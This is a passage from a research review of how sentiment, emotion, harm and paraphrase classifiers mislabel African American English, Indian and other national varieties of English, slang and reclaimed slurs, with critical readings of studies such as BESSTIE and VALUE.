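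Harris and colleagues found that AAE grammar made little difference to hate speech labels, but they had no SAE versions of the same sentences. Törnberg compared AAE and SAE versions of the same messages, so a difference in content cannot explain the gap. However, all the messages express confrontation or frustration, and nobody labelled them for anger, so the models may have been right about the AAE versions and missed the anger in the SAE ones. The AAE is also artificial and may contain more dialect features than a speaker would use. The experiment is good evidence of the direction of the gap in newer models, but it does not measure their error rate.

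### Predictions by neighbourhood

Dorn and colleagues also ran the cheaper models on all 2.7 million tweets and grouped the results by neighbourhood, using a newspaper's map that divides the county into 272. The table shows how the predicted rate of each emotion correlates with the neighbourhood's make-up, taking the median across models.

| Predicted emotion | African American share | White share |
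|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.27 | −0.51 |
| Joy | −0.10 | 0.27 |

An analyst who used these models to map the city's mood would therefore report more anger in Black neighbourhoods and more joy in white ones. The link between joy and the African American share is very weak, since a correlation of 0.10 accounts for only 1% of the variation. These figures exclude GPT-4o-mini and Latimer, because the researchers could afford to run them on only 2,500 tweets. The medians include Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek, whose labels barely agreed with those of any human annotator.

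Nobody labelled the 2.7 million tweets, so the correlations can't separate model error from real differences between the tweets. The labelled sample suggests that some of the difference is real. SpanEmo's false positive rates of 25% on the ordinary half and 60% on the AAE-dense half combine to 37% only if about two thirds of the tweets without anger were in the ordinary half. Together with its precision and recall, this implies that the reference labels record anger in a little under half of the AAE-dense tweets and about one in eight of the others. This doesn't mean AAE speakers are angrier, because the dialect score counts swear words and so tends to pick out heated tweets, and different people labelled the two halves. Even so, a model that made no mistakes could have predicted more anger in neighbourhoods with many AAE-dense tweets. The false positive rates are better evidence of bias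 than the map because they count only tweets in which the annotators found no anger.

### How the design could shift the error rates

Half of the reference labels depend on three people. If they were slow to mark anger, correct predictions would count as false positives and the gap would look too large. The labels don't show this reluctance. In-group annotators marked anger more often than outsiders did, even in AAE-dense tweets, and agreed well with each other about it. There was some reason to expect reluctance, because four of the twelve annotators also co-wrote the study, and the authors write that their own experience of being misclassified as aggressive informed the work.

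The anger gap probably looks smaller than it is because different panels labelled the two halves. Outsiders, who marked less anger than AAE speakers, helped to label only the ordinary tweets. Some anger predictions counted as false on those tweets might have been correct if AAE speakers alone had labelled them. More false positives on ordinary tweets lower the ratio.

For joy, the design has the opposite effect. At most two people labelled each AAE-dense tweet, compared with an average of 3.4 for the others. When one annotator saw strong joy and the other saw none, the tie rule described earlier counts the tweet as joyful, whereas a larger group could have outvoted the one who saw joy. Eight AAE-dense tweets had such a split, a large number compared with GPT-4o-mini's two dozen misses in the whole sample, so the true gap in missed joy may be well below fourfold. The same rule makes false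 anger look rarer, because a split vote counts as anger.

The age of the tweets could bias the result in either direction. Terms such as "finna" and "tryna" have had more than a decade to spread into training data, so the test may understate errors on current slang. Annotators who read the tweets years later may also have forgotten what some expressions meant, which would make the reference labels less reliable. The tested models are also dated, and nobody has repeated the test with AAE speakers' labels on the strongest current models.

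SpanEmo and RobertaGo give each emotion a score, and the researchers used a low cut-off, counting an emotion as present at 0.05 or above. A stricter cut-off would lower SpanEmo's 25% and 60%, though not necessarily by the same proportion. The low cut-off can't explain the gap in general, because GPT-4o-mini, which names emotions directly without a cut-off, had the highest ratio for anger.

### Positive and negative labels in matched tweets

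Language models can also label AAE tweets more negatively than their SAE translations, a tendency similar to missed joy. In *Dialectic Preference Bias in Large Language Models*, Hassan, Khattak and Seyyed-Kalantari (2025) had models label 5,000 AAE tweets as positive, neutral or negative, then label SAE translations of the same tweets by GPT-4o-mini. Llama 3.1 labelled 3,101 of the AAE originals negative, compared with 2,222 for Claude 3 Haiku and 2,099 for Phi-3. Llama may simply label more text negative in either dialect, so changes within pairs are better evidence of dialect bias. Of its 3,101 negative tweets, 298 became neutral in translation and 303 became positive, while 94 tweets went from neutral in AAE to negative in SAE.

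The study has no human labels, so it can show that a model labels a tweet and its translation differently, but not that the AAE label is the wrong one. For example, Claude 3 Haiku gave a negative label to an AAE tweet that thanks God for the morning and asks for strength because "these ppl irking my nerves", but a positive label to the translation, in which the people "are getting on my nerves". Both versions combine gratitude with annoyance, so a reader could defend either label.

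Translation can also change the sentiment. In another pair, "such a bitch" became "so difficult", which is milder in any variety of English. If translators often soften the wording, the AAE originals will get more negative labels even from a classifier without bias. A larger set of translated tweets has the same imbalance. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), a classifier labelled 1,306 tweets positive only in SAE and 258 positive only in AAE.

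The accuracy of sentiment classifiers on AAE is still poorly documented. In *NLP Bias and African American English*, Roy and Javed (2025) planned to compare VADER, the BERT variant RoBERTa, and two open language models, GPT-OSS and Gemma, on TwitterAAE, Blodgett and colleagues' corpus. The measures were to be accuracy, false negative rates and differences in score. They expected neutral or positive AAE to be mislabelled as negative or toxic, but their abstract reports no error rates, so it adds no evidence that this happens. TwitterAAE includes an estimate of each tweet's dialect but no sentiment labels, so people would have to label the tweets before accuracy could be measured. Rewriting labelled reviews from a dataset such as SST-2 in AAE avoids that work, but the resulting AAE is artificial.

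### Earlier tests of sentiment tools

Before 2025, researchers mostly tested word lists and small classifiers, and the direction of the gap between dialects depended on the tool. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, Nery and colleagues, 2024) tested three popular sentiment tools: VADER and TextBlob, which use word lists, and Flair, which was trained on labelled text. The test data were 500 tweets, subtitles from 634 YouTube film reviews, and transcripts of interviews with 142 African American speakers and 39 white speakers from Ohio.

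They counted the expressions in each text that appear in *Black Talk*, a dictionary of AAE with more than 1,800 entries. They then used regression to estimate how these expressions affect the score when other properties of the text, such as swearing and parts of speech, stay the same. The table shows these effects, with larger numbers meaning a greater shift towards a negative score.

| Tool | Tweets | YouTube reviews | Interviews |
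|---|---|---|---|
| VADER | 0.09 | 0.06 | not significant |
| TextBlob | not significant | not significant | not significant |
| Flair | not significant | not significant | 0.94 |

VADER's effects are small and appear only in web text, while Flair's only significant effect is in speech. Resende and colleagues conclude that word lists tend to be less biased than trained models, partly because people write their rules by hand. In one example consistent with this, Flair gave "All my friends on the porch and never in the house" a score of 0.98 out of 1, but −0.73 after the researchers replaced "friends" with a reclaimed slur and respelled two other words. VADER and TextBlob gave both versions zero. However, a tool that recognises few AAE words will often score AAE as neutral, which is also an error when the sentence is joyful. The study could not count such errors because no one had labelled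 the texts for sentiment.

The measure of AAE is also doubtful. The white speakers from Ohio used an average of 480 "AAE expressions" per interview, and the African American speakers used 434. The rates per sentence were almost equal. The dictionary evidently contains many words that everyone uses in at least some sense. Because the count does not distinguish the two groups, it is a poor guide to how a tool treats AAE, and it could hide a real bias or reflect the effect of ordinary words.

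Resende and colleagues also searched for pairs of sentences with similar meanings but extreme, opposite scores. Among the 243 pairs from the interviews, the worse-scoring sentence contained more of the listed expressions in 77% and fewer in 12%. Among the 568 pairs from YouTube, the figures were 48% and 37%. These totals combine the three sentiment tools with three toxicity tools, so they do not show how much of the pattern comes from sentiment. The results did not change significantly when the researchers left out texts with swear words, unlike in the later work on emotion.

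#### Text generated from AAE prompts

A biased classifier can also distort research on what language models write. Groenwold, Ou and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating African-American Vernacular English in Transformer-Based Text Generation*, collected 2,019 AAE tweets and paid crowdworkers to translate them into SAE. They cut the last five words from each version and had GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, complete the remaining text. They scored both the original endings and GPT-2's continuations with DistilBERT, a small classifier trained on film reviews, and with the average of VADER and TextBlob. The table shows the share of endings scored as negative.

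| Ending | Classifier | AAE | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | DistilBERT | 57.7% | 49.9% |
| Original | VADER and TextBlob | 19.7% | 20.3% |
| Written by GPT-2 | DistilBERT | 53.8% | 52.3% |
| Written by GPT-2 | VADER and TextBlob | 32.7% | 25.7% |

The original endings test the classifiers themselves, since the two endings in each pair were supposed to mean the same thing. AAE speakers confirmed this for 90% of a sample of 156 pairs. DistilBERT labelled the AAE endings negative more often than their counterparts, by almost eight percentage points, but the word lists did so slightly less often. Part of DistilBERT's gap may come from its lack of a neutral label. The word lists rated about 55% of the endings neutral, as expected for five-word fragments, and DistilBERT had to label each of those positive or negative. It may have relied on the dialect when the text contained little other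 evidence of sentiment.

Groenwold and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 generates more negative text when the prompt is in AAE. Both DistilBERT and the word lists score the continuations of AAE prompts as more negative, but whether GPT-2 widened the gap depends on the classifier. The gap shrank from 7.8 points in the original endings to 1.6 in GPT-2's continuations according to DistilBERT, but grew from −0.6 to 6.9 according to the word lists. If GPT-2 continued AAE prompts in AAE, the classifiers may also have misclassified its text.

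Newer models do not seem to write AAE with negative sentiment. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) reports average VADER scores of 0.135 for sentences by people, 0.146 for Gemma, 0.160 for Llama and 0.260 for GPT-4o, on a scale from −1 to 1. These figures cover only AAE, so we can't tell from them whether the models would write more positively in SAE. The comparison with human writing is also reliable only if VADER scores human and generated AAE equally accurately, and it may not if people use more of the idioms that its word list gets wrong.

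## Errors on slang and on national varieties of English

Sentiment classifiers do worse on some national varieties too. For *BESSTIE*, Srirag, Joshi and colleagues (2024) collected about 12,600 reviews and comments in Australian, Indian and British English, with labels from native speakers, and used them to train and test nine language models. Average scores were lowest on Indian English for both sentiment and sarcasm.

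### Reviews and comments from three countries

The reviews come from Google's pages for local businesses and other places. Srirag and colleagues chose cities in each country and left out tourist attractions, where visitors from abroad might have written many of the reviews. They kept only reviews with two or four stars, because those with one or five were too easy to classify. A small model they trained on the star ratings averaged an F-score of 0.96 on one- and five-star reviews, but 0.79 on the others they tested, those with two or four stars. The comments come from Reddit forums that native speakers picked for each country, such as AskAnAustralian, IndiaSpeaks and GreatBritishMemes.

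One native speaker per variety labelled each text as positive or negative and as sarcastic or not, and discarded texts that were not clearly positive or negative. The researchers then fine-tuned the nine models, training them further on labelled examples. Six were BERT or close relatives of it, and the other three (Gemma 2, Mistral Small and Qwen 2.5) were larger models that generate text. The table gives the average F-score of all nine when the training and test texts came from the same country.

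| Task | Australian | Indian | British |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment in reviews | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Sentiment in Reddit comments | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Sarcasm in Reddit comments | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.58 |

Qwen accounts for some of the gap in reviews. It averaged only 0.45 on reviews across the three countries, though it scored 0.82 on Reddit comments. About three quarters of the reviews are positive, so a model that called every review positive would score about 0.43. Qwen's training on reviews probably went wrong in at least one country. But even if Qwen had scored zero on the Indian reviews, the other eight models would average only about 0.72 on them, compared with at least 0.93 on the Australian ones.

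The Indian models had 1,648 reviews to learn from, compared with 946 for the Australian models, so they were not short of examples. The length of the reviews may have contributed to their errors. Indian reviews average 44 words, compared with 64 in Australia and 72 in Britain, so each one contains less evidence of the writer's opinion.

The preliminary test with star ratings found a much smaller gap. On two- and four-star reviews, the small model scored 0.76 for reviews from India, 0.79 for Australia and 0.81 for Britain. Reviewers, not annotators, supplied those labels. The test used only one model, but it suggests that the size of the Indian gap depends heavily on which models and labels are used.

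The sarcasm gap could arise solely because the share of sarcastic comments differs by country. Suppose a model finds 60% of sarcastic comments and wrongly flags 15% of the others in every country. Its F-score, averaged over the two labels, would be 0.73 on the Australian comments, of which 42% are sarcastic, and 0.68 on the Indian ones, of which 13% are. That difference of 0.05 is almost as large as the 0.06 gap in the table. The low scores in all three countries are a more reliable result. The best models, Mistral and a multilingual version of BERT, averaged only 0.68 on sarcasm.

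### Training on one country and testing on another

Srirag and colleagues also tested Mistral, their best model, on varieties other than the one it was trained on. Its sentiment scores stayed fairly stable, but for sarcasm, fine-tuning on one country's comments raised the score for that country substantially and lowered it for the others. The researchers conclude that sarcasm depends on local language and culture. But the forums also differ in subject. One of the Australian forums is about politics and one of the Indian forums is about Bollywood gossip, so the model may have learned what people in each forum are sarcastic about.

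For sentiment, the kind of text seems to matter more than the country. Mistral did worse when it was fine-tuned on reviews and tested on Reddit comments, or the reverse, than it did without any fine-tuning.

Srirag and colleagues then read samples of Mistral's mistakes. In 90 misclassified Indian texts they counted 97 dialect features, such as a missing article ("Kamal is playing cameo role") or a doubled "very" ("quantity is very very less"). They found only 9 such features in 70 misclassified Australian texts and 7 in 53 British ones. They take this as a sign that regional grammar makes classification harder. But they did not count the features in texts that Mistral classified correctly, which may contain just as many. Local expressions were about as common in the Australian errors (28 in 70 texts) as in the Indian ones (33 in 90).

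### How well the texts represent each variety

A single annotator's habits can shape a whole dataset, and two of the three annotators also helped write the study. To check the labels, a second native speaker relabelled 50 texts from each country. Agreement on sentiment (kappa) was 0.61 for Australia, 0.65 for India and 0.79 for Britain. Unreliable labels are therefore unlikely to explain the gap between Indian and Australian scores, though 50 texts give only a rough estimate of agreement.

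It is also unclear how much of the text is distinctively Australian or British. An Indian and a British annotator tried to identify the variety of 300 texts, and they agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.26). They agreed most often on Indian English. Many of the other texts evidently contain nothing that marks them as Australian or British, so the scores for those two countries reflect where people posted more than they reflect dialect.

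The reviews were also filtered by language, keeping only those that a program rated at least 98% likely to be English. Many Indians mix English with Hindi or another language in the same sentence. The Indian Reddit comments were rated only 87% likely to be English on average, which Srirag and colleagues attribute to such mixing. One comment that Mistral got wrong was "Bridge chori ho jaaega" (roughly, "the bridge will get stolen"), and a review written like that would probably have been filtered out. The review scores are therefore for Indian English with little mixing, so mixing cannot explain much of the gap in reviews. Without the filter, the average of 0.64 might have been even lower.

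### Sarcasm and local references

A model can miss sarcasm because it takes an ironic remark literally or because it has no information about the person or event the remark refers to. Singh, Srirag and Joshi (2025), in *Nek Minit*, distinguished these causes by letting models answer that they needed more context. They used 150 sarcastic texts each from the Australian part of BESSTIE, the Indian part, and a separate dataset of standard American English. The table shows the answers of Gemma 3, a mid-sized open model from Google.

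| Gemma's answer | American | Australian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic | 146 | 105 | 89 |
| Not sarcastic | 4 | 36 | 18 |
| Needs more context | 0 | 9 | 43 |

Most of the failures on Australian texts were literal readings, while most of those on Indian texts were requests for context. When Gemma could search the web, the Indian requests for context fell from 43 to 4, but the number of texts it called not sarcastic did not change for either country, so search didn't help it recognise irony. Telling the model which country a text came from barely helped.

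A more elaborate prompt, which had the model describe the situation, separate the writer's real beliefs from pretended ones, make a first guess and then check it, reduced both kinds of error. With this prompt, Gemma recognised 94% of the Australian texts and 91% of the Indian ones. However, every text in the test was sarcastic, so a model that labelled everything sarcastic would have scored 100%. GPT-4o, which graded Gemma's explanations, also gave higher marks with the new prompt, which suggests that at least part of the improvement is real. Measuring the rest would require texts that are not sarcastic. The comparison with American texts is also loose, because those texts came from a different source.

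### Why slang is hard for sentiment classifiers

Slang can reverse a word's polarity. "That jacket is sick" is praise, though "sick" is usually negative. Slang can also make an ordinarily neutral word positive or negative. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) includes the test sentences "This food is gas", which is a compliment, and "The movie was mid", which means it was mediocre. A word list with one sentiment score per word can't represent both the slang sense and the ordinary one.

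The same slang word can also mean different things to different groups. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Informal Language Processing*, give the example of "blazing", which can mean excellent in American slang and angry in British slang. A classifier that has learned only the American meaning could label an angry British post as positive.

Sun and colleagues built one of the first public benchmarks for slang from the subtitles of 100 American and British films. To test how familiar a model was with a slang term, they compared the probabilities it gave to the term and to a plain equivalent in the same sentence, such as "Good choice, that jacket is blazing" and "Good choice, that jacket is excellent". BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-3 all gave American slang higher relative probabilities than British slang, though the difference was smallest in GPT-3. In a second test, on example sentences from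 a slang dictionary, the models gave much lower probabilities to contemporary slang than to older slang.

A model may still interpret a word correctly when it assigns the word a low probability. Low probability even seems to have helped with detecting slang. Most of the models detected British slang better than American slang, apparently because they treated rare usage as a sign of slang. GPT-4 detected sentences containing slang with an F-score of 0.84, about the same as a RoBERTa model trained for the task. However, a model can detect that "blazing" is slang and still get its polarity wrong.

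Slang also changes faster than datasets do. The Reddit comments in BESSTIE date from 2024, so they can't test models on a term that became popular in 2026. *Can Large Language Models Understand Internet Buzzwords Through User-Generated Content* (2025) tested whether models could define Chinese buzzwords from posts that used them. All the methods did notably worse on words missing from the models' training data. Larger models handled these words better than smaller models from the same family.

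### Choosing and producing Australian and Indian slang

Models are much better at picking a slang term from a short list than at supplying one themselves. *Far Out* (Dilsiz, Srirag and Joshi, 2026) tested seven small models on 313 Australian and 64 Indian terms from Urban Dictionary, a user-written slang dictionary, after a native speaker of each variety had removed unsuitable entries. Examples include the Australian "smoko" (a morning break from work) and the Indian "prepone" (to move something to an earlier time). The models had to fill in the missing slang in the website's example sentences and in 1,492 longer scenes that Google's Gemini wrote around the same terms.

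On average, the models produced the exact term only 2% of the time. The researchers gave the four models that take instructions a hint that the answer was Australian or Indian slang, which raised this to 4%. When given four options, the models were right 49% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

Both figures are imperfect measures of understanding. Many words can fit a gap, and Dilsiz and colleagues did not test how often Australians or Indians would supply the exact term. The multiple-choice test may be too easy because the wrong options were random terms from the same variety. For "i just got bitten by a ____", the options were "mossie", "gonski", "ripping" and "munted". A model that has not learned that a mossie is a mosquito can still rule out the last two by grammar.

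The researchers also sorted 120 of OLMo 2's worst answers, half for Australian slang and half for Indian slang. Of the models tested, OLMo 2 came closest to the right terms when it had no options to choose from. The examples in the table are all Australian or general slang.

| Type of error | Missing term | Model's answer | Australian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal word | maggot bag (meat pie) | pie | 5 | 8 |
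| General substitute | absolute unit (very large person) | behemoth | 7 | 15 |
| Related word with another meaning | bogan (unsophisticated person) | heavy metal band | 10 | 10 |
| Misread situation | a kangaroo loose in the top paddock (not very bright) | more to this picture | 11 | 16 |
| Unrelated or incoherent | amber fluid (beer) | 34 | 27 | 11 |

These errors would affect sentiment labels to different degrees. Reading "maggot bag" as "pie" loses the humour but probably not the polarity, whereas reading "a kangaroo loose in the top paddock" as a remark about hidden complexity misses an insult. Dilsiz and colleagues conclude that most errors show partial understanding, which is true of the sample as a whole, but 45% of the Australian errors were unrelated or incoherent answers.

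The models chose the right term more often for Indian slang (54%) than for Australian slang (44%), the reverse of the order in BESSTIE. The Indian figure is based on only 64 terms, and some, such as "prepone", are easy to work out from their parts. The tasks also differ, because a review can be hard to classify even if it contains no slang. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that models always do worse on Indian English. The largest model had about seven billion parameters (adjustable numbers), so the results are weak evidence about the strongest current systems.

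### Teenage slang

Some teenage slang can be praise or mockery, depending on the conversation. In *Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language*, Mehta and Giunchiglia (2025) explain that "let him cook" means "let him get on with it" when gamers say it of a skilled player about to win a tournament, but is ridicule when they say it of someone who boasts of being able to beat them and follow it with laughter and skull emojis. "You ate that up" can likewise praise a drawing or mock a selfie.

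Mehta and Giunchiglia collected 100 expressions that people born since 2010 use online. They tested 24 users aged 11 to 14, 18 parents, 12 professional content moderators and four language models. The table gives the rounded percentage of correct answers about an expression's basic meaning, how that meaning changes with context, and whether the expression could be harmful.

| Group or model | Meaning | Context | Harm |
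|---|---|---|---|
| Users aged 11 to 14 | 98 | 96 | 92 |
| Moderators | 72 | 45 | 38 |
| Parents | 68 | 42 | 35 |
| Claude | 68 | 56 | 42 |
| GPT-4 | 64 | 52 | 38 |
| Gemini | 62 | 49 | 36 |
| Llama 3 | 58 | 42 | 33 |

Three of the four models did better than the adults on context, though none came close to the young users. Those users had an advantage because the researchers judged everyone's answers against interpretations that young people had approved. The comparison is also poor evidence about sentiment labels, because the prompts gave the models each expression by itself and asked how its meaning might vary. A classifier would usually have the message, including any laughter or emojis that mark it as mockery. But a sentiment dataset that separates each message from its conversation, as GoEmotions did for its raters, removes some of the best clues.

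### Reclaimed slurs

A reclaimed slur is often hard to interpret without knowing who is speaking. Members of a group may use a word such as "queer" with pride, although others have used it as an insult. The best measurements concern harm rather than sentiment. Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, started with 109 tweets by people who listed non-binary pronouns in their profiles. They replaced the slur in each tweet with eight LGBTQ slurs in turn. Six transgender or non-binary annotators then judged whether each version would be harmful if its author belonged to the group the slur targets, and if its author did not.

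The annotators judged 15.5% of the posts harmful when the author belonged to the group and 82.4% when the author did not. Part of this difference comes from the instructions, because most of the criteria for harm, including using a slur as an insult, applied only to authors outside the group. The result still shows that the same text can need different labels depending on who wrote it, so a classifier needs information about the author to label such text correctly.

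The models flagged far too many posts by group members as harmful. Without any information about the author, GPT-3.5 had a recall of 0.97 but a precision of only 0.18, which, with the 15.5% above, implies that it flagged about four in five harmless posts. Telling it that the author belonged to the group raised its F-score only from 0.30 to 0.39. When the prompt also included four worked examples with explanations, the share of harmless posts it flagged fell to a little over a third. The same examples reduced Llama 2's share from about 70% to about 20%. Much of the error therefore came from how the models used the information about the author.

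These rates probably overstate the problem in everyday posts. The researchers chose tweets that an automated toxicity detector had rated highly toxic, so the test consists of texts that are hard for such programs to classify.

Some posts reveal the author's identity, for example by using "us" for the group. No model's F-score exceeded 0.24 on these posts, even with the worked examples, and the researchers conclude that the models don't use such clues effectively. But the scores are low largely because few of these posts were harmful. The published recall figures suggest that only about 15 of the 464 were, and with so few, even a modest false positive rate leads to very low precision. GPT-3.5's figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 60% of the harmless posts in this set, compared with about 80% overall.

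The particular slur also explained at least 19% of the variation in the language models' scores when the models had no information about the author, but no more than 5% of the variation in the annotators' labels. The study did not test sentiment, but a sentiment classifier that relied on the slur in the same way would tend to label proud or joking posts as negative.

### Affectionate insults and understatement

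Friends often insult each other affectionately, and to classify these messages correctly a model needs to have learned the social convention as well as the words. Dorn and colleagues cite research on trans and non-binary communities that use mock rudeness to build solidarity and prepare each other for real hostility. A classifier that scores only the literal meaning would label such a message negative, though Dorn and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. Tint, in *Guardrails, not Guidance*, found that when prompts contained LGBTQ slang, replies from models including GPT-4o expressed more negative emotion, but this finding does not show how the models label the slang itself.

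By a convention of understatement in British English, "not bad" can be warm praise. A classifier that chooses only between positive and negative may get the label right and still miss how pleased the writer is. BESSTIE uses only those two labels, so it can't detect this kind of error. A test that could would need a finer scale, such as one to five stars, and labels from people who know the convention.

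### Progress with newer models

According to *How do Language Models Generate Slang* (2025), earlier systems needed large sets of training examples to interpret slang, but more recent language models do well without them.

Denitto and Savoldi (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?*, tested language models' definitions of LGBTQ slang, including terms such as "slay" that are also used in AAE. For two models, they checked 50 answers per model by hand in each of two conditions. Given only the term, Claude Sonnet 4.6 defined 70% correctly, and its errors were most often giving an everyday meaning or not recognising a rare word. When the prompt also included an example sentence and identified the term as queer slang, all 50 definitions were correct. Llama 4 Scout improved from 64% to 90%, and the remaining answers were partly correct.

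Claude may have succeeded partly because it had seen the examples before. In a separate test, it appeared to have memorised more than half of the example sentences, which came from Urban Dictionary. But both models failed to define "lesbotorium" on its own and then worked out its meaning from its example sentence, so they can interpret at least some unfamiliar words from context. Their definitions sometimes left out that a term was reclaimed or could be hurtful when an outsider used it. The researchers had removed hostile and vulgar examples, so the test doesn't show whether the models can tell affectionate uses from insulting ones.

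Newer models have therefore narrowed the gap most on vocabulary, at least when the slang appears in a sentence. Better prompts have also reduced errors on local sarcasm and reclaimed slurs, but those results come from older or smaller models. No one has measured whether the strongest models of 2026 still label Indian English less accurately than Australian or British English, or how often they mislabel affectionate insults and understatement.

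## Paraphrase and similarity errors across dialects

Researchers have tested paraphrase classifiers on dialect far less than they have tested sentiment classifiers. Sentiment and emotion research has labels from AAE speakers, comparisons of many tools and a benchmark for three national varieties. For paraphrase, the main direct evidence is VALUE, a 2022 benchmark that tested one small model, mostly on AAE that a program had generated from SAE. Other varieties have even less coverage. *DiaLLM* (2026), a study of adapting language models to British, Indian and Australian English, names BESSTIE as the only dialect benchmark specific to those varieties, and BESSTIE covers only sentiment and sarcasm. Most of the remaining evidence comes from related tasks, such as scoring how similar two texts are or judging translations.

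### Why word overlap misleads

A simple way to guess whether two texts mean the same thing is to count the words they share:

overlap = words that occur in both texts / distinct words in the two texts together

*VALUE* (Ziems, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives the AAE sentence "He been ate", which means "He ate a long time ago". The table compares the AAE sentence with this paraphrase and with a sentence that has a different meaning.

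| Compared with "He been ate" | Shared words | Distinct words | Overlap | Same meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He ate a long time ago. | he, ate | 7 | 2/7 = 0.29 | Yes |
| He has been eaten. | he, been | 5 | 2/5 = 0.40 | No |

The incorrect match shares more words with the AAE sentence than the correct match does. AAE expresses the distant past with one word where the SAE sentence uses four, so the correct match contains many words that the AAE sentence lacks. "Been" also occurs in the SAE passive, where it has a different function.

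Modern classifiers don't count words like this, but they can learn from their training data to rely on word overlap. PAWS showed this within standard English. BERT, trained on Quora question pairs (QQP), classified only 33% of word-swapped pairs correctly. The training data helps explain the low score. Zhang and colleagues found that about 1,000 of the 400,000 pairs in QQP contain the same words in a different order, and 80% of those are paraphrases, so a model that accepted them all would usually be right. Only 31% of the PAWS pairs made from Quora questions are paraphrases, so a program that always answered "paraphrase" would score about 31%. BERT scored only slightly higher, which suggests that it accepted nearly all of them. One pair it wrongly accepted was "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?"

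Because of dialect, two texts with the same words may differ in meaning, and two with few words in common, such as "He been ate" and "He ate a long time ago", may mean the same. Training on PAWS can teach a model about only the first case, because all its pairs have high word overlap.

### How VALUE turns SAE into AAE

VALUE is a rewritten version of GLUE, a popular collection of language tests that includes QQP, the film review dataset SST-2 and the similarity dataset STS-B. Ziems and colleagues wrote 11 rules based on linguists' descriptions of AAE. A program analyses the grammar of each sentence and applies a rule wherever its conditions hold. The rule for negative concord, for example, applies to a negated verb with an indefinite object and turns "He doesn't have a camera" into "He don't have no camera".

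The program also replaces individual SAE words with AAE counterparts, picking one at random when a word has several. Ziems and colleagues extracted candidate pairs from Blodgett and colleagues' tweets and removed poor matches by hand, which left 1,988 pairs, such as "with" and "wit" or "sister" and "sista".

To check the grammar rules, the researchers worked with AAE speakers from Atlanta's Black community through DataWorks, a Georgia Tech initiative. Three speakers judged each of 2,556 sentences alongside its SAE original. The table shows the share of each rule's changes that they accepted.

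| Rule | Example | Accepted by most | Accepted by all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop auxiliary verbs | We better than before. | 97% | 77% |
| Add "been" or "done" | I done wrote it. | 95% | 73% |
| Use "it" or "dey" for "there" | It's some milk in the fridge. | 91% | 58% |
| Use "gonna" or "finna" for the future | I'm finna leave. | 95% | 79% |
| Use "got" for "have" | "got to" for "have to" | 96% | 85% |
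| Leave verbs uninflected | She study linguistics. | 97% | 82% |
| Negative concord | He don't have no camera. | 96% | 74% |
| Negative inversion | Can't nobody hear you. | 95% | 69% |
| Drop the possessive "'s" | Rolanda bed | 98% | 85% |
| Drop "who" or "that" | a whole lot of people don't wanna go | 94% | 58% |
| Add "ass" | I divorced his ass. | not judged | not judged |

The speakers found the last rule sensitive because outsiders have often mistaken these constructions for swearing, so the researchers left it out of the check. The speakers also helped write the questions. The table is based on the question "Do the words and the order of the words make sense?"

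That question tests grammar, but a rewritten sentence can be good AAE and still differ in meaning from its original, which matters more for a paraphrase label than for most sentiment labels. For example, the rule for "been" and "done" adds one of the two words at random to past-tense verbs with a time expression, although "done" marks completion and "been" marks the distant past. "I ate yesterday" can therefore become "I been ate yesterday". Dropping the possessive can also confuse readers. The speakers noticed that "How I see someone deleted Instagram account?" could be about an account that someone deleted or about seeing that someone deleted one. In both cases, the test keeps the label that people gave the original pair.

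### RoBERTa's accuracy on AAE

Ziems and colleagues trained the language model RoBERTa on the original SAE data, then tested it on SAE and three AAE versions. The first AAE version has only the grammar changes, and the second also has the word swaps. The third is a smaller set of sentences that AAE speakers had either approved or translated themselves. The figures are averages of three training runs. For QQP and SST-2, they are percentages of correct answers, and for STS-B, they are correlations with human similarity ratings, multiplied by 100.

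| Test | SAE | AAE grammar | AAE grammar and words | Speaker-checked AAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP (paraphrase) | 90.9 | 89.8 | 89.5 | 89.2 |
| STS-B (similarity) | 89.4 | 88.3 | 88.5 | 88.2 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 94.6 | 93.2 | 92.4 | 92.0 |

Performance fell slightly on all three tests. With the full set of changes, the error rate rose from 9.1% to 10.5% on QQP, about 15% more errors, and from 5.4% to 7.6% on SST-2, about 40% more. The same model lost more accuracy on sentiment than on paraphrase, possibly because the "ass" rule changed 31% of the SST-2 sentences but only 16% of the main questions in QQP. Other classifiers have treated that word as a sign of hostility.

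The grammar changes alone account for 1.1 of the 1.4 points lost on QQP, so training a model on AAE vocabulary would probably not be enough. Some of the loss also comes from a lack of AAE training data. Training RoBERTa on both the SAE and AAE versions raised its score on the fully rewritten QQP pairs from 89.5 to 90.1.

The speaker-checked results are the best evidence that faulty rules don't fully explain the drop. The QQP set has 5,628 items, and speakers wrote the translations for 2,696 of them. The SST-2 set has only 592 items, so its 2.6-point drop amounts to about 15 sentences. Neither comparison is exact, because the SAE scores come from the full tests and the checked sets may contain harder items.

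According to the published counts, the rule that replaces "there" with "it" or "dey" changed 63% of the main questions in QQP, compared with 1% to 4% of the texts in every other dataset. The 63% may be a mistake, because few questions contain that use of "there". If it is correct, the QQP test relies heavily on a disputed construction, since some of the speakers objected to this change in questions, as when "is there a place?" becomes "is it a place?"

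Accuracy also doesn't show whether a model misses true paraphrases or accepts false ones. A model that relies on overlap between texts should mostly miss true paraphrases when one text is in AAE, but Ziems and colleagues don't report the two kinds of error separately. They also left out MRPC, the news paraphrase dataset, because it is proprietary. The user liuyanchen1015 later posted a version of MRPC under VALUE's name on the data-sharing site Hugging Face (*VALUE_mrpc_been_done*), but without test results.

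### One question rewritten or both

The difficulty of the QQP test depends on whether the program rewrote one or both questions in each pair. The table shows an invented pair, with spellings from VALUE's word list.

| Version | First question | Second question | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
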